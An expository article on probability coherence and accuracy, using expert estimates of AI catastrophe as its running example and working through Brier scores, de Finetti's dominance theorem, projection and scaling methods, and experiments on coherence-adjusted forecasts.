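# Does Forcing Coherence on Expert AI Risk Estimates Improve Their Accuracy?

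## What is a coherent set of estimates, and what is an accurate one?

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe come mostly from human judgement, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to compute a rate. Researchers collect these estimates through expert elicitation, which means asking people who know the field for numbers in a planned procedure such as a survey, a panel or a forecasting tournament. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it follows the rules of probability, and *accurate* to the extent that it is close to what happens. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) treats these as two separate "gold standards" of judgement, which it calls coherence and correspondence. Researchers can check coherence as soon as the experts answer, but they can check accuracy only once the outcome is known. It is therefore tempting to correct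 incoherent estimates in the hope of making them more accurate.

A hypothetical expert fills in a questionnaire like the one used for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts and experienced forecasters in May and June 2026. In that survey, a "catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, and "rapid progress" means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

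| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| AI causes no catastrophe by 2100 | 93% |
| A catastrophe from any cause happens by 2100 | 8% |
| AI progress is rapid | 40% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, if progress is not rapid | 2% |

Each answer looks reasonable alone, but together they are incoherent in three ways. The first two add up to 105%. The expert also rates an AI-caused catastrophe as more likely than a catastrophe of any kind. Finally, the last three answers imply a probability of 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 2% = 5.2% for an AI-caused catastrophe, less than half the 12% in the first row. Changing the 40% would not fix this, because a weighted average of 10% and 2% cannot exceed 10%. The 10% and the 2% echo the real panel's medians for rapid and slow progress; the other four answers are invented.

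### The rules

Four rules cover clashes like these. P(A) is the probability of A, and P(A given B) is the probability of A assuming B happens.

- An event and its complement sum to 1: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities sum to 1.
- A narrower event is never likelier than a broader one that contains it.
- A total probability is the weighted sum of the conditional ones: P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

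All four follow from one definition. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) calls a list of numbers coherent if a single probability measure assigns every event on the list the number beside it. This means we can give each way the world could go a weight of zero or more, with the weights summing to 1, so that each event's probability is the total weight of the cases in which it happens. The cases with any catastrophe include all those with an AI-caused catastrophe, so if the AI-caused cases weigh 12%, the total for any catastrophe must be at least 12% and cannot be 8%.

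Knowing the rules of probability does little to prevent incoherent estimates. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) report the probabilities that one of them gave for how another would die: 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for any other disease and 0.12 for an unnatural death. These cover every cause of death, so they should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.95. The estimates are also inconsistent in a less obvious way. Assuming a natural death, the assessor gave heart failure 0.41 and cancer 0.31, a ratio of 1.32. The ratio should be the same without that assumption, because both causes are natural, but the unconditional figures have a ratio of 1.22.

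### Accuracy and calibration

The Brier score is a common measure of a probability's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The invented expert's 12% gets a score of (0.12 − 0)² = 0.0144 if AI causes no catastrophe by 2100, and (0.12 − 1)² = 0.7744 if it does. With several questions, one adds or averages the scores.

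Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Predd and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes that an event has probability 0.6. Her expected penalty is 0.24 if she announces 0.6 and 0.2425 if she announces 0.65, so exaggerating makes her expected score worse. Without squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for announcing 0.6 and 0.47 for announcing 0.65, and a forecaster who wanted a good score would have a reason to misreport.

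Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. Events given a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. Lindley and colleagues use a meteorologist as an example. Nobody can validate a single statement that the chance of rain is 2/3, but rain should fall on about two-thirds of all the days given that chance. If it falls on only half, the meteorologist is not calibrated. The forecasts may still be useful, though, because a listener who knows this can interpret "2/3" as "1/2".

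A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be fairly useless. Suppose it rains on 3 days out of 10. Someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Someone who says 80% on the three wet days and 10% on the seven dry ones is poorly calibrated, since it rained every time they said 80%, but their average score is 0.019.

### What coherence leaves open

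Coherent estimates can be badly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a model matched the superforecasters in July 2026. Suppose two people had been asked in January whether that would happen within the year. One said 5% yes and 95% no, which is coherent. The other said 80% yes and 40% no, which is incoherent because it adds up to 120%. The squared errors total 0.9025 + 0.9025 = 1.805 for the coherent pair and 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 for the incoherent pair, so the incoherent pair was more accurate.

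An incoherent set can contain a number that is exactly right. Someone who gives a fair die a 1/6 chance of landing on six and a 0.90 chance of landing on anything else has the first figure right and the second wrong. The two sum to 1.067 instead of 1, which shows that at least one is wrong but not which. Predd and colleagues proved that for every incoherent set, some coherent set gets a better total score however events turn out, but many other coherent sets score worse than the incoherent one.

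Coherence also concerns one source's numbers, not whether people agree. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. A researcher who gives this outcome 70% and its complement 30% is coherent, and so is one who gives them 0% and 100%. Their estimates cannot both be accurate, but no arithmetic on them shows which researcher has made a mistake.

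One person who gives two probabilities for the same event, on the same evidence, has certainly made an error, whereas two people may differ because they know different things. This distinction matters a good deal for diagnosing errors, but we can reasonably ignore it when merging two estimates into one. Lindley and colleagues remark that, from a purely formal viewpoint, it makes no difference whether two estimates of the same event come from two people or from one person using two methods.

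A summary of a group's estimates can break the rules of probability even when no member's estimates do. For example, three experts might estimate the probabilities of three possible causes of the first major AI accident, exactly one of which must be the actual cause. The first expert answers 80%, 10% and 10%, the second 10%, 80% and 10%, and the third 10%, 10% and 80%. Each expert's estimates sum to 100%, but the median for each cause is 10%, so the medians sum to 30%.

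Grace and colleagues' survey contains a different kind of group-level oddity. Some respondents saw a narrower version of the extinction question, restricted to extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. This appears to break the rule that a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and it is good reason to suspect that the wording affected people's answers. But it doesn't show that any individual respondent was incoherent, because each saw only one version.

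Two estimates that seem to conflict often describe different events. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if developers and governments carry on as they are. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. But MIT's definition of catastrophe includes a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or a collapse of democratic norms, while the Institute's requires the death of a tenth of humanity, so one person could hold both views without contradiction. Similarly, the Institute's own respondents gave a median of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and 2% for a catastrophe by the same year.

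Differences in definition do not explain every gap between estimates. The Institute compares its panel's 2% estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity with the 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades that it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Extinction is the narrower event, so the difference in definition makes the disagreement larger than the two percentages suggest.

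### Three procedures that go by the name of forcing coherence

The invented expert from earlier gave 12% for an AI-caused catastrophe and 8% for a catastrophe from any cause. Making such estimates consistent can mean any of three different things.

One way to make the estimates coherent is to adjust them by calculation, without involving the expert. *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, by Osherson, Lane and colleagues, starts from the idea that people often know something about the chances of events but cannot express it coherently. Its method replaces a judge's estimates with the nearest coherent probability distribution. If "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes to the estimates, the method is least-squares projection. Applied to this pair alone, it moves both numbers to 10%.

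Lindley and colleagues compare someone reconciling incoherent probabilities to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances do not fit together. Because true measurements must obey plane geometry, the surveyor can use the misfit to improve the estimates. The comparison relies on there being something true to recover, so one of their two approaches assumes that the person questioned has, in some sense, a coherent set of probabilities that the questioning has distorted. That assumption is easy to doubt for someone who had never thought about the year 2100 before the questionnaire. The other approach avoids it by having an outside investigator treat the answers as evidence for updating the investigator's own probabilities.

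In a second procedure, the researcher points out to the expert that 12% is more than 8% and asks for revised estimates. The expert's reply can add information that a calculation would lack. For example, the expert may have read "any cause" as "any cause other than AI". In that case the expert's beliefs were coherent, with 12% for AI and 8% for everything else, and the right correction is to raise the 8% to 20% (ignoring the chance of both). Projecting both estimates to 10% would have misstated both beliefs. But a busy expert may change whichever number is quickest to change, and the revised estimates will still pass the coherence check.

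The third procedure leads a panel's members towards agreement, either by discussion or by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymous questionnaires repeatedly and see a summary of the panel's answers between rounds. MIT's study used Delphi. Agreement does not guarantee coherence, since a panel could settle unanimously on incoherent estimates such as 12% and 8%. Members whose estimates are all coherent could also still disagree as much as they did at the start.

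### Why the question matters for AI catastrophe

In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, put the number in its headline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that figures like this sound scientific and have no data behind them. (Shendruk's article then restates the claim as a more than 10% chance by 2030. That is a narrower event, and nothing in the original post gives it so high a probability.)

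The objection about data is a strong one, and it applies to most judgements about one-off events. Lindley and colleagues list three ways to test a subjective probability: compare it with a value computed from theory (as for a royal flush) or estimated from frequencies (as for a road accident), check the person's calibration, or check that the numbers are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. There is no frequency of AI catastrophes to compare with, and a handful of answers about one unprecedented event cannot establish anyone's calibration on events of that kind. Only the coherence check is available now, which explains much of its appeal.

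Waiting a few years barely helps to show which expert's estimate is more accurate. Suppose one expert gives an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.3% and another gives it 10%, and 2030 passes without one. Their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.01. Someone who had found them equally credible should now favour the first by 0.997 to 0.90, or about 1.1 to 1. A catastrophe would separate them much more sharply, but too late for anyone to act on the answer. So researchers have to test whether forced coherence improves accuracy on questions that resolve sooner, and then argue that the result carries over to estimates of AI catastrophe.

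## Does probability theory guarantee that coherent estimates score better?

It does, in a limited sense. In 1974, the statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that for every incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set has a better total Brier score whatever happens. Predd and colleagues extended this theorem to a broad family of scores and proved that no other set of estimates does at least as well as a coherent set in every case. A researcher can therefore know today that an expert's incoherent answers about the year 2100 are less accurate, in total, than some coherent alternative. The theorem doesn't show which coherent set to choose, or whether any particular estimate in it will be more accurate than the original.

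### An expert whose answers add up to 90%

Suppose an expert gives a 2% chance to AI causing human extinction by 2100, 8% to AI causing a lesser catastrophe, and 80% to neither. Exactly one of the three must happen, so the answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 90%. Least-squares projection adds a third of the missing 10 points to each answer. Proportional scaling divides each answer by 0.9, which keeps the ratios between them the same.

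| Estimates | Extinction | Lesser catastrophe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's answers | 2% | 8% | 80% |
| Least-squares projection | 5.3% | 11.3% | 83.3% |
| Proportional scaling | 2.2% | 8.9% | 88.9% |

Summing the Brier scores of the three estimates gives a total for each way things could turn out (lower is better):

| Estimates | If neither happens | If the lesser catastrophe happens | If extinction happens |
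|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's answers | 0.0468 | 1.4868 | 1.6068 |
| Least-squares projection | 0.0435 | 1.4835 | 1.6035 |
| Proportional scaling | 0.0207 | 1.6207 | 1.7541 |

Projection scores better than the expert's answers in every column. Scaling does much better if neither happens and worse in the other two cases, because it puts most of the missing probability on "neither". Scaling has a better expected score than projection if the true chance of "neither" is above about 87%, but only projection is sure to improve the total.

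Projection guarantees a better score, but it multiplies the extinction estimate by 2.7. Every coherent set that beats the expert's answers in all three cases puts extinction between about 4.9% and 7.1%. This rules out what may be the most natural correction, which assumes the expert subtracted wrongly and meant 90% for "neither". Answers of 2%, 8% and 90% would score 0.0168 if neither happens, far better than projection, but 1.7768 if extinction happens, which is worse than leaving the answers alone.

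### Why the nearest coherent set wins

The proof for the Brier score is geometric. It treats the expert's three answers as the coordinates of a point, (0.02, 0.08, 0.80). Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for the event that happens and a 0 for the others, so extinction is (1, 0, 0). The summed Brier score is the squared distance between the expert's point and the point for the actual outcome.

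De Finetti showed that the coherent sets of estimates are exactly the weighted averages of the possible outcomes. In this example they fill a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The expert's point lies slightly off the triangle. A perpendicular line from it meets the triangle at (0.053, 0.113, 0.833), which is the least-squares projection. The expert's point, the projection and any corner form a right-angled triangle whose longest side runs from the expert's point to the corner. The projection is therefore closer than the expert's point to every corner, so it has a smaller squared error whichever outcome occurs.

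Pythagoras' theorem also implies that the gain is the squared length of the move, 3 × 0.0333² = 0.0033, in all three columns of the table.

Sometimes the nearest coherent point lies on an edge of the coherent region, and the angle there can be wider than a right angle. It can't be narrower. If it were, a small step from the nearest point towards the corner would end up even closer to the expert's point. That step would stay inside the coherent region, because an average of coherent sets is coherent, so the "nearest" point would not have been the nearest. For an expert's point f, its projection g and any possible outcome v, this gives

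|f − v|² ≥ |g − v|² + |f − g|².

A wider angle makes the gain larger. For the expert who gave 12% to an AI-caused catastrophe and 8% to a catastrophe from any cause, projection improves the total score by 0.0008 if there is no catastrophe or if AI causes one, but by 0.0408 if something else causes one.

The guaranteed part of the gain is often tiny. When exactly one of several outcomes must happen and projection adds the same amount to each estimate, the gain is the square of the error in the sum, divided by the number of outcomes. The estimates for the four causes of death in Lindley and colleagues' example summed to 0.95, so projecting them would improve the total score by about 0.0006. Better information about the world can easily improve the score more. If neither catastrophe happens, an expert who had said 90% for "neither" instead of 80% would have improved their score by 0.03, nine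 times the gain from projection.

### Which scores carry the guarantee

Predd and colleagues require the scoring rule to be proper, continuous and additive. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. It is continuous if a tiny change in an estimate never makes the score jump, and additive if the total score is the sum of the scores for the separate events.

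Their general proof has the same structure as the geometric one but replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence, which is the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for announcing one probability when another is correct. Each proper score has its own divergence (squared distance for the Brier score), and the inequality above holds for all of them.

Making estimates coherent can worsen their score if the scoring rule is not proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example using absolute error, the size of the difference between estimate and outcome. In the example, exactly one of three outcomes must happen. A forecaster who gives each of them 0% is incoherent and has a total error of 1 whichever happens. A forecaster who gives each of them 1/3 is coherent but has a larger total error of 2/3 + 1/3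 + 1/3 = 4/3. So a study that measures accuracy by average absolute error can find that making estimates coherent worsens their accuracy, without contradicting the theorem.

Later work relaxed the other two conditions. Pruss (2021) recounts in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* that the result also holds for continuous scores that are not sums, although the first published argument for this had flaws. Pruss then identified the weakest condition that can replace continuity and constructed a discontinuous proper score for which the guarantee fails. The Brier score meets all the original conditions, so these results don't affect its use in forecasting.

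### Panels and long lists of questions

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi turned projection into a method for whole panels, called the coherent approximation principle. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, describes how the researcher pools every judge's estimates and applies least-squares projection to the whole pool. The judges can answer different questions, so one can estimate the chance of A and another the chance of "A and B". If all the judges are coherent and answer the same questions, the method gives the ordinary average of their answers.

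For a panel, the guarantee applies to the experts' total score, so an individual expert's score can get worse. If one expert gives an event 10% and another gives it 30%, the method changes both estimates to 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the first expert's Brier score worsens from 0.01 to 0.04, while the second's improves from 0.09 to 0.04.

Finding the nearest coherent set of estimates is easy for three outcomes but very hard for a long list of related questions. Thirty yes-or-no events can combine in about a billion ways, and a general solution has to assign a probability to each combination. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Osherson and Vardi's program searched for an approximate answer and took hours on an ordinary-sized panel.

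The faster algorithm of Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues works on a few estimates at a time, such as those for an event and its complement, or for "A and B" together with A and B separately. It projects them onto the nearest coherent values, then moves to the next group, going through the whole list repeatedly. Because every step is a projection, no step can worsen the total Brier score. On 1,598 events from a stock-market forecasting study with 47 participants, the program took about ten seconds.

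The shortcut can leave some incoherence behind. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance, and each pair has a 0% chance of happening together. Any two of the events pass the check, but the three together are incoherent because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 100%, and these add up to 150%.

### A better total can contain a worse number

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from election forecasting. A language model estimates a 0.40 chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance that the same candidate wins by at least 5%. The second event can't happen without the first, so it can't be more likely. Projection moves both estimates to 0.45.

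If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, projection has improved both estimates. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first estimate was exactly right and projection has made it worse. Yuan and colleagues conclude that whether projection improves the forecasts depends entirely on the unknown true probabilities. That is correct for each estimate taken alone, but the total score improves in both cases. With true probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, the expected sum of the two Brier scores falls from 0.49 to 0.475, because the second estimate's score improves by more than the first's worsens.

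The same thing happens to the expert with the 2% extinction estimate. If there is no extinction, the squared error on that estimate rises about sevenfold, from 0.0004 to 0.0028. The total error still falls because the estimate for "neither" improves, so someone who uses all three estimates gains. A journalist who quotes only the extinction figure has no guarantee that the adjustment made it more accurate.

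The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) credits Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson with a related objection to using the theorem to argue that rational people must be coherent. For example, a person might know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, but assign probabilities of 0.7 to heads and 0.6 to tails. Every coherent pair that is certain to get a better Brier score assigns heads a probability other than 0.7. Projection, for instance, changes the estimates to 0.55 and 0.45, so the estimate for heads no longer matches the chance the person knew.

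The obvious correction is to keep the 0.7 and change tails to 0.3. That pair has the best expected total, 0.42, compared with 0.465 for projection and 0.51 for the original numbers. But it isn't guaranteed to beat the original numbers, because if the coin lands tails, it scores 0.98 and they score 0.65.

Pettigrew (2012), in *Roundtable on Coherence*, replied that evidence cannot impose the kind of constraint on beliefs that this objection needs. Even if he is right, his reply gives a researcher no reason to overwrite a well-supported estimate. If one of an expert's estimates rests on good evidence and another is a guess, it makes sense to change the guess. Projection does not account for that difference unless the researcher designs it to.

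### Very small probabilities

Least-squares projection treats a move from 2% to 5.3% as equal to a move from 80% to 83.3%, because both are 3.3 points. This is statistically justified if the expert's answers equal coherent probabilities plus random errors of the same typical size, because the method then finds the most likely coherent probabilities. But a 2% and an 80% from the same person are unlikely to have errors of the same typical size. An expert could easily overstate or understate an 80% chance by ten points, but can understate a 2% chance by at most two.

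This matters more for smaller estimates. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.3%. If someone with that estimate had also given a 95% probability to no such catastrophe, the two answers would add up to 4.7 points less than 100%. Projection would raise the 0.3% to 2.65%, nearly nine times the original, and most of the new figure would come from carelessness about the 95%. Scaling would give 0.31%.

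When an expert's probabilities add up to more than 100%, projection can reduce a small one to zero. An expert who gives 2% to extinction, 12% to a lesser catastrophe and 96% to neither has a total of 110%. The nearest coherent set is 0%, 8% and 92%. Even if extinction happens, this set gets a better (lower) Brier total than the expert's answers, 1.853 against 1.896, because lowering the 96% reduces the score by more than lowering the 2% raises it. Still, few people would want a risk assessment that changed a 2% chance of extinction to 0%.

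The Brier score allows this because it measures absolute error. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares it with the logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. In its example, an earthquake has a true probability of 0.001. Forecasts of 0 and 0.002 have the same expected Brier score because each is off by 0.001, but under the logarithmic score the forecast of 0 has an infinite expected penalty. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that the Brier score should not be used to evaluate forecasting systems at all, because it encourages very small or zero probabilities too much. This objection is serious for rare disasters but goes too far for ordinary questions, where the two scores usually rank forecasts similarly.

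The adjustment depends on the score used. For the logarithmic score, the projection multiplies the odds of every estimate by the same factor. (The odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The expert's 2%, 8% and 80% become 2.9%, 11.4% and 85.6%, and the 0.3% in the other example becomes 1.2%.

Proportional scaling is also a projection. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) shows that it finds the nearest coherent set of estimates when generalised Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratios between probabilities, is the measure of distance. The formulas of Predd and colleagues then give the matching proper score, which is the sum of all the estimates plus the negative logarithm of the estimate for the event that happens. Lower is better. Under this score, scaling improves the expert's total from 1.123 to 1.118 if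 neither catastrophe happens and from 4.812 to 4.807 if extinction happens. Least-squares projection worsens the total from 1.123 to 1.182 if neither happens. Each method's guarantee therefore holds only under its own score.

The choice also affects how a researcher should combine experts' estimates. In Pettigrew's example, one flu expert assigns a probability of 0.5 to a pandemic and 0.1 to no pandemic, while another assigns 0.2 and 0.6. With least-squares projection, the combined probability of a pandemic is 0.5 whether the researcher averages the estimates before or after correcting them. With scaling, it is 0.54 if the researcher corrects each expert first and 0.5 if they average first. The order doesn't matter with scaling if the researcher uses a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them.

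Even a researcher who keeps the Brier score can choose how far the extinction estimate moves, because the theorem allows a different score for each event, including a Brier score with extra weight. If errors in the extinction estimate count a hundred times as much as the others, the expert's answers become 2.05%, 13.0% and 85.0%, which are sure to score better than the original answers under the weighted score. The theorem therefore supports an extinction estimate of 5.3%, 2.9%, 2.2% or 2.05%, depending on which errors the researcher considers worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Aaron Bronfman with a sharper version of this point, that it may be reasonable to keep incoherent estimates if every set sure to beat them under one reasonable score risks a terrible result under another.

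### When the rules are wrong

All these guarantees assume that the researcher has correctly listed what can happen. If the expert who answered 12% and 8% took "any cause" to mean "any cause other than AI", the rule behind the projection does not apply. If AI then causes a catastrophe and nothing else does, the projected answers score worse than the originals on the questions as the expert understood them, at 0.82 against 0.7808.

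The three-way question about extinction has a similar problem. Some experts may count extinction as one kind of catastrophe, so that their 8% already includes the 2%. In that case, the 8% and the 80% should add up to 100%, and projection raises them to 14% and 86% and leaves extinction at 2%. The same three answers therefore give an adjusted extinction risk of 2% if the expert counted extinction as a catastrophe, and 5.3% if not.

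Checking the rules takes work when there are many questions. Yuan and colleagues had a language model write sets of related questions, and used a language-model judge to discard those whose logical relations were wrong. The judge rejected 1 of 1,581 negations and 35 of 404 sets of outcomes of which exactly one was supposed to happen. The researchers then read 50 approved sets of each kind and found no mistakes, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6% for each.

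The theorem also assumes that the forecast does not influence the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a mind reader who controls whether an event happens. The mind reader makes it happen if someone holds the incoherent probabilities 0.8 for and 0.1 against, and otherwise chooses the outcome that gives the person's estimate a bad score. Anyone who switches from those probabilities to coherent ones will then score worse. One answer among a thousand in a survey will hardly affect what AI companies or governments do. A published panel estimate could, if a figure of 5.3% prompted precautions that a figure of 2% would not have. Scoring both figures against the same outcome would then ignore the effect that publishing one rather than the other had on the outcome.

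## Do people's estimates become more accurate when researchers make them coherent?

Making people's estimates coherent usually makes them more accurate. In every experiment below that scored people's answers before and after a coherence adjustment, the adjusted answers were more accurate on average. De Finetti's theorem guarantees this improvement for the total Brier score. The experiments can still show how large the gain is, whether it appears under measures without such a guarantee, and whether people with coherent answers know more than other people. The evidence that they know more is much weaker, which is a problem for coherence weighting.

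### Stocks, basketball and house prices

Predd and colleagues applied their fast version of projection to five existing sets of forecasts. Students at Rice University had forecast stocks in one quarter of 2000 and economic indicators in one quarter of 2001. Basketball enthusiasts had forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners had forecast the local property market and pollution. Each panel had 17 to 47 members, and each member gave probabilities for 10 simple events and 24 compound ones, such as "A and B" or "A or not B".

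| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Stocks | Economy | Basketball 1 | Basketball 2 | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
| Each person's forecasts adjusted separately | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.257 |
| Plain average of the panel | 0.286 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| Whole panel's forecasts adjusted together | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.220 |

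Across the five sets, adjusting each person's forecasts separately lowered the average score by 13%, plain averaging lowered it by 16%, and adjusting the whole panel together lowered it by 22%. Joint adjustment includes averaging, because it moves different people's estimates of the same event to a common value. Its improvement over plain averaging is therefore the best measure of what coherence adds for a researcher who would have averaged the forecasts anyway. That improvement ranges from 3% to 14%. It is largest for stocks, probably because those questions drew on 30 simple events instead of ten, so fewer people assessed the same event and there was less to average.

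Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. The original stock and housing forecasts scored worse than that, and they still did after researchers made each person's forecasts coherent.

Predd and colleagues also used a measure they call slope, which is the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't. No theorem guarantees that adjustment will improve slope, but separate adjustment raised it in all five sets, from 0.125 to 0.169 on average. Joint adjustment raised the average to 0.158 but left slope unchanged for the economic forecasts.

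This is evidence that coherence helps, but part of the gain may require no knowledge of stocks or basketball. People often rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone, and adjustment then lowers the estimate for "A and B". Events of that form happen less often than events like "A or B", so lowering their estimates helps separate events that happen from those that don't, even if the forecaster is guessing.

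### Fifty analysts and four tribes

An experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts gives a closer view of what adjustment corrects. The analysts read about a detainee from a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common twelve attributes were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language, and which of the twelve the detainee had. These figures are enough to calculate the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe: 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. (The calculation assumes that, within a tribe, having one attribute makes the others no more or less likely.)

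The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to 166% on average. When the same analysts estimated the probability that the detainee came from one of the two friendly tribes and the probability that he came from one of the two hostile ones, their answers added up to nearly 100%. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. People give possibilities more total probability when they judge them separately than when they judge them as a group.

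To explain the adjustment, the researchers use a hypothetical analyst whose four answers add up to 120%.

| Tribe | Correct probability | Analyst's answer | Adjusted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| B | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 46% | 40% | 35% |
| D | 31% | 30% | 25% |

Least-squares projection subtracts five points from each answer, which moves the answers for A and B closer to the correct figures and those for C and D further away. The experiment measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between an answer and the correct figure. For this analyst, that error is 8.5 points both before and after the adjustment, but the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.0406 to 0.0306, as the theorem requires.

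An analyst whose answers were all too high would gain much more accuracy. Answers of 30%, 40%, 55% and 40% add up to 165%. Projection turns them into 13.75%, 23.75%, 38.75% and 23.75%, which reduces the mean absolute error from 16.25 to 7.25 points.

The real analysts were closer to this second case. Adjustment cut their mean absolute error from 23 points to 15, a fall of 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% below the original error. Averaging alone could not have done this, because the averaged raw answers would still add up to 166% and so miss the correct figures by at least 16 points per tribe.

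The 61% looks less impressive compared with simple alternatives. An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25% would have had an error of 13.5 points, lower than the typical analyst's error after adjustment. One who copied the tribes' population shares would have had an error of 9.5 points, about the same as all 50 analysts combined. The researchers also applied the same adjustment to random numbers, and the error fell from 33 points to 21, or 36%. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting a total that was far too high, which takes no knowledge of the tribes. The analysts did know something, because averaging the estimates of larger groups produced more accurate rankings of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not.

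Half of the analysts had trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard intelligence technique for rating each piece of evidence against each hypothesis, and used it for the task. Their answers added up to 177%, compared with 154% for the other half, and their mean error was 26 points, compared with 21. With only 25 people in each group, chance could explain both differences. Still, there was no sign that the technique made estimates more coherent, and adjusting the estimates to make them coherent almost erased the difference in accuracy between the groups.

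Proportional scaling had a slightly smaller error than least-squares projection in this test (13 points instead of 15), but one set of correct answers isn't enough to show which method is better in general.

### Giving coherent people more weight

Coherence weighting gives people's answers less weight in the group average the further projection has to move them. In the analysts' experiment, the weight was e^(−5d), where d is the distance moved (the square root of the summed squared changes). The hypothetical analyst's answers move by 0.10, so they would get 61% of the weight of a fully coherent colleague's answers. Answers of 50% for all four tribes would move by 0.50 and get 8%. The weighting made the group average slightly less accurate than equal weights did.

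Other researchers have had better results. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. That figure combines the effects of adjusting the estimates to make them coherent and weighting them. In the paper's two experiments, 58 psychology students judged sets of four related statements on 60 general-knowledge topics. The statements in one set were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was.

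In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues used the same data to separate those effects. They adjusted everyone's answers first, then compared weighted averages with equal-weighted ones. Weighting alone cut the mean absolute error by up to 21.4%, the best result from many combinations of weighting formula and group size. That result came from simulated groups of 100, which the researchers built by drawing repeatedly from about 30 students.

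The 21.4% is hard to interpret because it is based on mean absolute error. When every statement is either true or false, averaging people's answers cannot reduce this error, so the equal-weighted benchmark gained nothing from combining people. Unlike the Brier score, absolute error also rewards people for exaggerating their certainty. Collins and colleagues note that their strongest weightings often gave the most weight to people who were both coherent and certain, so some of the gain may reflect added certainty instead of added knowledge. This objection applies less to the 30% from Karvetski and colleagues, who used the Brier score.

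The largest test used nearly half a million estimates of events connected with the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that adjusting the estimates to make them coherent gave significantly more accurate results when people were weighted by their likely credibility than when they were not. This comparison doesn't show how much the adjustment itself contributed, because it didn't include a plain average.

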